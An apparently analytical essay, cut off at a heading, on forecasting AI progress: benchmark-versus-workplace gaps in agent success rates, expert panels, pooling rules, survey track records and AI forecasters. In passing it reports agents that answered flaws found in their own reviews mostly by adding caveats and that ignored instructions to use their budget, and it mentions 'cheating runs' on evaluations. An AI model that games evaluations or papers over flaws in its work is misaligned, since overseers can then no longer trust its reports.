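Based on Naam's figures, benchmark trends put the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's best models at almost nine hours in autumn 2026. If the 50% horizon is about five times as long, as it was in METR's first study, such a model should complete about 91% of tasks that take a person three hours. But OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed only 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. Anyone who uses a benchmark to forecast delegated work needs to know what causes this difference and whether it will last.

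### What OpenAI counted

According to OpenAI's November report, the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar.

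| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories measured from August to October, so they may overlap with the narrower tasks. Still, a company that plans to use agents mainly for inference and serving code should expect much lower rates than the overall ones.

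OpenAI explained its method in September, when it published its first set of success rates. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. Nobody timed a person doing the same work. If the estimates were twice the true times, the "two-to-four-hour" tasks would take a person one to two hours.

OpenAI also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40 tasks, fails at 40, and the outcome of another 20 is unclear. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Unclear outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work, so excluding them may remove many of the tasks that differ most from a benchmark.

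In the September figures, a task counted as successful even if a researcher had stepped in to help. Researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents succeeded at 60% of tasks with help available, and needed help in half of those successes, their unassisted success rate would be 30%. Naam notes that OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so a trend line should not join the two sets of figures.

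### Changes in what researchers delegate

According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in the tasks researchers choose to delegate. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove this problem, because a three-hour monitoring task is much easier for an agent than three hours of work on serving code.

In the invented example below, researchers delegate only these two kinds of work.

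| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, share of tasks | 25% | 50% |
| Monitoring, success rate | 60% | 79% |
| Serving code, share of tasks | 75% | 50% |
| Serving code, success rate | 10% | 25% |
| Overall success rate | 22.5% | 52% |

The overall rate rises by 29.5 points. October's success rates applied to March's mix of tasks would give an overall rate of 38.5%. Better agents therefore account for 16 points of the rise, and the change in mix accounts for the other 13.5.

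Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Between January and August, agents used notably more text for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But researchers also delegated more high-level and long tasks, which would have lowered the average success rate. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

A forecaster with access to a company's records can keep the mix constant, as in the example. An even better method is to save about 50 requests with the agent's starting files and give the same requests to each new agent. This also accounts for changes that can't be seen in the mix, such as researchers handing over harder monitoring tasks than before.

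No such correction covers the work that people do themselves instead of delegating. High-level planning made up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. The 46% success rate therefore applies only to delegated tasks, and the rate on other research tasks of that length is probably lower.

### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that these records contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google's figures, published with its Gemini Argon model, cover only one period, so they can't be used to measure growth.

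Naam estimates benchmark horizons by converting Epoch index scores with the five-point rule. The results are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its record, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its record. He also finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI agrees that there is a gap, but there is disagreement over what it means. Newsroom America reports that the company found its models did worse on employees' assignments than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

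The two sides of the comparison behind Naam's multiples use different tasks and different ways of estimating human time. The benchmark side is also converted from an index rather than measured by testing the same agents. Some of these differences would produce a large gap even if agents were equally capable in both settings.

### Experts and newcomers

METR's human completion times are for skilled people who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code can be much faster. Naam writes that some estimates put the difference as high as tenfold.

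If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced researchers, a task listed at 16 minutes might take one of METR's testers up to 160 minutes. The gap with the benchmark would shrink from 33-fold to about 3.3-fold at OpenAI, and from 41-fold to 4.1-fold at Google. If employees were only three times as fast as newcomers, the gaps would still be 11-fold and 14-fold.

OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take", which could mean a novice or an expert. Correcting for expertise could therefore explain most of Naam's gap or none of it. A company can measure the effect of expertise in its own work by timing a new hire and an experienced employee on the same ten tasks.

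### Ambiguous requests

Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete using the instructions given, but researchers at work send half-finished requests, change their minds, or ask for something that turns out to be impossible. The agent's own tools also sometimes break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for failures from these causes, so they should not account for much of the remaining 33-fold gap.

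OpenAI's two October rates can be used to check the size of a reasonable adjustment. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the type of curve METR uses gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This matches Naam's figure only by coincidence, because his includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. If one request in ten was impossible, the 80% horizon on the others would be 26 minutes. If one in five was, it would be 44 minutes, which is still less than three times the unadjusted figure.

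Someone who wants to know what a model can do should remove impossible requests, but a manager who wants to know how many of next month's assignments it will finish should leave them in, because her staff will keep writing unclear requests.

### Why the success rate matters

OpenAI's rates for longer tasks are 46% and 35%, so calculating an 80% horizon from them requires extrapolating to much shorter tasks. If the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks were 38% instead of 35%, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would fall from 16 minutes to 7. At 32%, it would rise to 28 minutes. The same changes would move the 50% horizon only between 2.0 and 2.3 hours. Results on short tasks would narrow the range for the 80% horizon considerably.

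The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate. On the curve, agents at OpenAI have a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. If a benchmark horizon of nine hours at 80% corresponds to about 44 hours at 50%, the gap is 20-fold at 50%, compared with 33-fold at 80%.

A forecaster should take the discount from a success rate close to the one being forecast. One way to apply the discount is to multiply the real task's length by it, then read the success rate for that longer task off the benchmark curve. With a discount of 20, a three-hour task at OpenAI counts as a 60-hour benchmark task, and the expected success rate is 43%, close to the recorded 46%. With a discount of 33, the expected rate is 33%, which is clearly too low.

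### Is the gap growing?

More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If that is right, the benchmark trend will not make up the difference.

OpenAI's March and October rates provide a rough check over a slightly longer period. The table is based on a separate curve fitted to each month's two rates.

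| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At an 80% success rate, progress was very slow, as Naam says. At 35%, it was almost as fast as METR's latest benchmark trend, in which task length doubles every 3.6 months. The simplest evidence of fast growth comes from comparing success rates directly, without fitting a curve. In October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so task length at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. This holds only if the mix of tasks did not become much easier.

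The curve became flatter because agents improved most on long tasks. Failures unrelated to task length could produce this pattern. If one request in six always fails because it is unclear or a tool breaks, agents need to complete 96% of the other requests to reach 80% overall, but only 60% of them to reach 50%. As models improved, the 50% horizon would then rise quickly while the 80% horizon barely moved. This is a concern for anyone who plans to leave agents unsupervised, but it doesn't mean the models have stopped improving.

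The 80% row is also the least certain, since it relies on the long extrapolation described above. Naam's claim of a widening gap is therefore plausible for work that must be reliable and weaker for work where half the attempts can fail.

METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before points the other way. Zvi, writing before Naam's article appeared, takes it as a sign that no observed bottleneck prevents a further speed-up, although Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Building better models is real work, so agents that helped only on benchmarks could not have caused the acceleration. However, a company can speed up without agents that handle long tasks reliably, because a researcher can gain a lot from agents that fail half the time if each failure is easy to notice. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running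 at least four agents at once.

### When code passes the tests but not the review

Software has a second gap, between code that passes tests and code that a project will accept. METR asked maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review agents' code that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and they rejected some of it. Tests check whether the program behaves correctly in the cases someone thought of. A maintainer also has to consider whether other people can understand the change, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it will cause trouble later.

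Multiplying a model's test pass rate by the share of passing changes that reviewers would accept gives the share of tasks on which it produces acceptable work. If a model passes 80% of tasks and reviewers would accept 60% of the passing changes, that share is 48%. The 60% is an illustration, and a team can find its own figure by having someone review 30 passing changes without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote them. Reviewers reject some human work too, so the right comparison is the acceptance rate for people's code.

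The reasons for rejecting changes matter as much as the rejection rate. A badly named function takes a minute to fix, while a change built on the wrong design may have to be redone. Agents can often respond to review comments, but most benchmarks don't let them. A score that counts every rejected change as worthless would therefore underestimate what the agent contributes to a team.

The discount may also change as models improve. If developers train models mainly on whether tests pass, pass rates could rise while acceptance rates stay the same. If they also train them on reviewers' decisions, the gap could close quickly. Comparing two reviews done six months apart is a better way to judge how the discount is changing than relying on either argument.

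### Expensive projects

Benchmarks usually don't account for the cost of experiments, but research often depends on spending a limited budget well. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure this with an "expenditure horizon", which predates METR's November update. The horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets, and the person for larger ones.

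METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, which METR valued at roughly $2,500.

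Six AI models then tried to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. At $2,500 for each 1%, a person with $10,000 would be expected to improve it by about 4%. Estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

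These figures come from one unusual project, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain. Still, the figures fit a pattern METR had seen in earlier tests, where agents did well on cheap tasks and fell behind as budgets grew. The Decoder adds that the competition's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. The agents apparently had less trouble producing usable ideas than finding enough good ones to justify a large budget.

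A single discount would therefore mislead a company whose projects vary widely in size. A discount measured on $200 tasks could be much too small for a $20,000 project, even if both take a person the same number of hours.

### Work that needs judgement

Much office work has no equivalent of a test suite. Lee points out that goals may change during the work, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work, so there is less reason to expect AI capability in it to follow the trend in coding.

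METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America reports that models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The grades for evaluation design rose from below METR's bar to just above it in a year, but a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. Work can also exceed a minimum standard without being something an expert would use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

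AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test closer to a complete research project. Researchers wrote down the main questions from two of their unpublished papers. Agents then had six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in credits to answer the same questions. The researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

The research team spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats to the paper. Both agents stopped with more than half their model budget unspent, despite instructions to use it.

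Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. But several of these failures would not appear in a benchmark of separate four-hour tasks, because an agent could pass most of the individual steps and still spend six days on the wrong idea. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers similarly complain that agents lack "research taste".

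### Choosing a discount

If the gap between benchmark results and real work stays the same size, real work follows the benchmark trend at the same slope, but later. The delay is the number of doublings in the gap multiplied by the doubling time. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI reaches a given task length in real work a year after it does on the benchmark. A 33-fold gap means a delay of about 18 months. Naam similarly notes that even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings.

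The difference between experts and newcomers is the best candidate for a constant factor, because it depends on the people whose times set the scale, not on the models. A consistent error in estimating task lengths would also stay constant. To correct for either, a forecaster can divide the benchmark horizon by a fixed number and extend the usual trend.

Other gaps may grow, including those caused by unclear requests when a job demands high reliability, by large budgets, and by work that needs judgement. Even a modest difference in pace compounds over time. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the 50% horizon at work doubles every five months, the first grows tenfold in a year and the second about fivefold, so a 20-fold gap becomes almost 40-fold.

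Forecasters should measure the gap between benchmark results and real work at least twice, about six months apart, on the same kind of work and at the success rate that matters for the decision. If the gap has stayed the same within the margin of error, they can forecast real work by applying a fixed delay to the benchmark trend. If it has grown, they should extend the trend in real work and use the benchmark only as an early sign of change. A company that checks 60 tasks with a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so small changes in the gap mean little.

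Suppose agents at a company now complete 40% of its four-hour tasks, and their success rate falls with task length as steeply as in the curve fitted to OpenAI's October rates. If progress on the company's tasks matches the benchmark trend, the success rate will be about 75% in a year. If the task length agents can handle doubles every five months instead, it will be about 67%. Nobody has measured a reliable trend for four-hour tasks that depend mostly on judgement, so the forecast for those should leave a substantial chance that the rate will still be close to 40%.

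## Asking experts for probabilities

When there is no trend to extend, or there is reason to doubt that a trend will continue, a forecaster has to ask people what they expect. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. The structure keeps them from answering different questions, starting from different data or copying one another.

### Running a panel

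A good panel mixes people who build or test AI models with people who have forecast other subjects accurately. The first group knows the tools, and the second is used to turning arguments into numbers. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The panelists predicted what would follow if models achieved certain hypothetical test results. Conditional questions like these separate disagreement about what models will do from disagreement about what would follow if they did it.

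Experts should all start from the same dated sheet, which gives the exact question, the current record, the edition of the test and the recent trend. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran a survey at the end of 2024 in which respondents saw different baselines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the organisers updated their reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some people reasoned from a best SWE-bench Verified score of 55% and others from 72%. The survey also gave AI companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, partly because it used an OpenAI number from August. The true year-end figure was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have answered $14 billion from the first figure and $19 billion from the second.

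Each panelist then privately writes down a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile. If the question is about the best time horizon next June, a 10th percentile of 20 hours means the panelist sees a one in ten chance of a result below 20 hours. Asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles before the median helps, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

The organiser then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and panelists answer again in private. Sharing reasons is meant to expose misread questions and outdated facts, so a panel that still disagrees afterwards has not failed. The organiser keeps the answers from both rounds, because the second round is less useful than the first if everyone moves towards the most senior person's known opinion.

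### Pooling five answers

Suppose five people estimate the chance that the best public time horizon will quadruple by 30 June 2027, under the rules of the earlier question. The figures are invented.

| Panelist | First answer | Odds | Revised answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster | 20% | 0.25 | 35% | 0.54 |
| Economist | 35% | 0.54 | 35% | 0.54 |
| Model evaluator | 45% | 0.82 | 45% | 0.82 |
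| Software developer | 60% | 1.50 | 60% | 1.50 |
| Researcher at an AI company | 90% | 9.00 | 65% | 1.86 |

The simplest pooling rule is to take the median, which is 45% in both rounds. The other common rule, the geometric mean of odds, is to multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability. In the first round the product is 1.49 and its fifth root is 1.08, so the pooled probability is 1.08 ÷ 2.08, or 52%.

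Sharing reasons revealed two mistakes. The superforecaster had used METR's old seven-month doubling time, and the company researcher had counted models that customers can use only with individual approval, which the question excludes. With their revised answers, the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 48%.

The two rules differ most in how they treat a very confident panelist. If the researcher had first answered 99% instead of 90%, the median would have stayed at 45%, but the geometric mean of odds would have risen from 52% to 64%. An answer of 100% would have forced the geometric mean to 100%, whatever the others answered. That sensitivity is useful if the researcher knows something the others don't, but harmful if she is overconfident. The median is therefore safer for a large or unfamiliar group, while the geometric mean of odds suits a small panel whose members the organiser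 has some reason to trust. The organiser should choose the rule before seeing any answers.

Combining ranges takes more care. If one panelist is nearly sure the result will be between 10 and 20 hours and another is nearly sure it will be between 40 and 80, averaging their endpoints gives 25 to 50 hours, which neither believes. *FutureEval Spring Results*, a report on a contest at the forecasting site Metaculus, describes a better method for numeric questions. Metaculus averages the probabilities that forecasters give to each possible value, so the pooled forecast keeps both ranges and shows that the panel is split.

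### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The largest regular panel on AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which began in June 2025. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. At its launch it also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweights to match the US population. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote down their reasons.

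Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Group | Best 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
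| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. With more than seven months of the year left, this was already above the public's median and most of the way to the other two medians.

The experts' median was low because it implied an old rate of progress. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes 1.2 doublings, and the survey opened about eight months before the end of the year. The implied doubling time is therefore about seven months, the figure METR published in March 2025. METR's later estimate for models since 2023, a doubling time of 131 days, would have given 5.8 hours. Naam's autumn figure of almost nine hours can't settle the question, because it was converted from the Epoch index.

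The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. A rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours during 2030 would mean one doubling every 29 to 39 months, a sudden slowdown to less than a quarter of the pace they expected for 2026. Some experts may expect that, but it seems likelier that many answered each question separately. An organiser could catch this by showing panelists the doubling time their answers imply before asking for revisions.

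An earlier LEAP survey, from November and December 2025, asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The apparent five-year error is based on a score from only 15 problems. According to a comment on the institute's article, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. The forecast and the result differ by about three problems, and five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%.

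The site also changes its problems regularly, and the institute counts the best score on any set, so a new set can raise the result through luck but can't lower it. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average has a 16% chance of getting five or more right on one set of 15, and about an even chance of doing so at least once in four sets. The experts were probably still too pessimistic, since they expected about two correct answers in a year and the score passed that within weeks. But the result is weak evidence of how far off they were.

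### Inside METR

METR's own staff expected faster progress than the LEAP panel. They answered an informal poll around the end of 2025, when the longest 50% horizon METR had reported was 2 hours 42 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the best 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between these gives a median of about 22 hours. Reaching that would take three doublings in roughly a year, or one about every four months, compared with the seven months implied by the LEAP experts' answers several months later. METR's staff forecast the 50% horizon and the LEAP experts the 80% horizon, but the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so this can't explain much of the difference.

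Only ten people answered the question about 32 hours, and twelve answered the one about 16. Around half were technical researchers, and the person who ran the poll suspected that the sample leaned slightly towards people who expect fast progress. One METR employee who made forecasts in January wrote a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that her figures for software already felt "much too conservative".

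The staff's most useful answer may have been their third, which gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. They thought METR might not have enough long tasks to report a figure. By May the suite had run short of long tasks, and the poll never specified whether a new suite, like the one METR used in November, would count.

Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, gave similar odds. In early February 2026, their odds in the market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* were 71% for more than 16 hours and 23% for more than 32 hours. Traders could have read the staff's forecasts first, so the two sets of odds may not be independent.

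### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's survey is more informative because all its questions about 2025 have closed. AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the starting point, the median forecast and the result.

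| Quantity | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

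The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some of the accuracy was luck, though. The RE-Bench result covers five of the test's seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, and a newer model might have scored higher.

The written reasons show how some forecasts went wrong. On Cybench, some respondents called the test hard without extending the trend in its scores, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. A few RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, the highest possible score by Epoch AI's calculation. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall, because estimates at the time put them at 5% to 10% of the test. OpenAI's later audit implied a ceiling of about 84%, which is below the median forecast. A list of each test's likely ceiling would have prevented the errors on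 RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The outdated baseline explains part of the error, but revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in the year, while most forecasters who explained their reasoning seem to have expected two- to threefold growth. People who follow AI closely can evidently predict test scores much better than commercial results. AI Digest repeated the exercise for 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds questions about uplift, but those can't be resolved before the year ends.

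### Wording and delay

Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of panel. Sarma and colleagues note that framing effects can move the dates surveys give for general AI by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, an organiser can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for its chance of happening by 2030. A person's answers to the two questions should fit the same probability distribution, but many people's don't. An organiser can ask the same panel both questions and return any contradictory answers to the people who gave them.

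Readers can misunderstand a question as easily as panelists can. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios, and the institute corrected this after readers objected. A predicted vote share can be very different from a probability. Someone who is sure that progress will end up on the border between slow and moderate might expect 55% of panelists to choose slow and 45% to choose moderate, without believing that slow progress has a 55% chance.

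Large surveys also take a long time to publish. Early in 2026, the latest one available to Sarma and colleagues was a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so a one-year forecast from it would have expired nine months before publication. In the 21 months between the survey and its publication, the record on the Epoch index rose from o1's 142.7 points to GPT-6 Astra's 166. By the usual rule of thumb, that is between four and five doublings of the time horizon.

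Such surveys can still show how researchers' long-term views change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour 48 years earlier. Answers that move this much in a year are a poor basis for a forecast eighteen months ahead. A small panel that answers within a week is more useful, provided the organiser reopens the question if a new record appears in the meantime, as happened to LEAP in May.

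### Who has done better

The fairest comparison between specialists and trained forecasters comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

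With only 38 questions, chance can hide a real difference between two groups or make equally good groups look different. If the groups are equally good, each has about a one-in-eight chance of beating the other on at least 23 of the 38 by luck. Only some of the questions were about AI. On three AI benchmarks that the Forecasting Research Institute examined, both groups underestimated progress.

AI Digest's respondents, who mostly expected fast progress, appear to have forecast benchmark results more accurately than the LEAP experts, but the two groups answered different questions in different years. Within AI Digest's sample, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Expecting fast long-term progress therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make someone a good one-year forecaster.

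Trend lines have no clear advantage either. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was off by about as much as the AI Digest median, and Ho and colleagues' straight line missed the effect of reasoning models. But for the 80% horizon in 2026, extrapolating a recent trend would have been much more accurate than the LEAP medians.

The record is small, and the settled questions are not independent. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so one unexpected advance can make every forecast too low. If the errors on five questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent questions. Nobody can yet rank experts, superforecasters and trends with confidence, but a common feature of the errors is that people often start from an outdated rate of progress. Panelists who forecast slower progress than the latest trend should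 therefore have to give a specific reason.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now produce a forecast for a few dollars, and they have become very good at general questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

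Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a latest average of −0.26, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. A team of all 274 bots scored −12, so adding weak forecasters made the pool much worse. In the spring contest, pooling the best two bots had beaten the best one alone, and adding bots beyond about ten brought no further improvement.

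Results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Half of the score comes from questions taken from prediction sites, where forecasters can see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. An AI could therefore match superforecasters on these questions largely by staying close to the market price, but a company's private question about coding agents has no market price to follow.

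Few of these questions resemble forecasts of AI capability. Typical ones in the spring contest concerned Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to go public, and they settled within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls AI progress an exception to these systems' success because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which the article counts as a miss. One explanation is that good forecasters start from historical base rates and adjust them slightly, which works badly when the rate keeps rising. Another is that the yearly underestimates are correlated and amount to one mistake, in which case forecasters might overestimate progress in the next few years.

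Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on scientific advances, including 1,141 AI papers. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 events between January 2024 and March 2026. For events after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. It correctly judged whether a described advance would happen 49% of the time, but always answering no would have scored 57%. The models were also overconfident in these judgements.

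All six models predicted dates that were too late, by a median of four months for the best and 26 for the worst. Part of this lateness may come from how Wu and colleagues chose the events, since they included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose certain advances are equally likely to come at any time from the start of 2025 to the end of 2027. A forecaster who always answers mid-2026 would be right on average, but would seem about ten months late on the advances that had come by March 2026. One of the study's open questions avoids this problem because nobody knew the answer when the models made their predictions. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and the models predicted when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

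Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 AI advances. People answered 73% of the yes/no questions correctly and GPT-4o 52.5%. Some people may have partly remembered the results, though they were told to skip any they recognised, and GPT-4o was an old model by then. The study shows that a model can be good at explaining how an advance might work but bad at judging whether it will happen. It doesn't show how well the best forecasting systems would do, because none of the six models tested was among the systems that now win tournaments.

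AI forecasters can also contradict themselves. Asked separately, a forecaster may give a higher chance that a time horizon will exceed 40 hours than that it will exceed 20, even though any horizon above 40 hours is also above 20. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small model to compare a forecaster's answers and reasons across related questions. It reduced such contradictions by 82% to 90% and the forecasts' average squared error by 9%. Simply asking the same question ten times and pooling the answers reduced the error by 7%.

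Someone who adds an AI system to a panel can copy the easy part of this by asking about several thresholds and both the yes and no versions of each question, then sending contradictions back with the reasons attached. Telling the system to assume that AI progress is fast doesn't correct its caution. According to experts Astral Codex Ten consulted, the system then just raises every number without working out what would follow from fast progress. It is more useful to give it the same dated sheet as everyone else and record its answer separately. Several copies of one model should count as one panelist, since they are likely to make the same mistakes.

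## Turning the evidence into a dated forecast

Suppose a forecaster in late November 2026 must estimate the chance that METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 100 hours for a public model by 31 May 2027. METR's main estimate must reach 100 hours, with cheating runs counted as failures, and a figure METR calls unreliable does not count. The forecaster needs a starting time horizon, a growth rate, a spread to cover errors, and the chance that METR publishes a result in time.

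### From 40 hours to 127

The forecast's starting level comes from a second-hand source. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That suggests roughly 40 hours, but it would also fit 35 or 45, so anyone betting on the question should start from the exact figure in the update by Kinniment and colleagues.

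With a doubling time of 3.6 months, six months contain 1.67 doublings, so 40 hours would grow to about 127 hours (40 × 2^1.67). METR's interval for the doubling time ran from 2.1 to 4.9 months, which gives 290 hours at the short end and 93 at the long end.

The six months are also an assumption, because METR plots horizons against release dates. Suppose GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, set the 40-hour level, and the next record-holder must be released by the end of April to leave a month for testing. That allows almost eight months of progress and gives a forecast of about 181 hours. If 40 hours instead describes the frontier on 20 November, there are only 5.3 months of progress, and the forecast falls to 111 hours.

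### The spread around the centre

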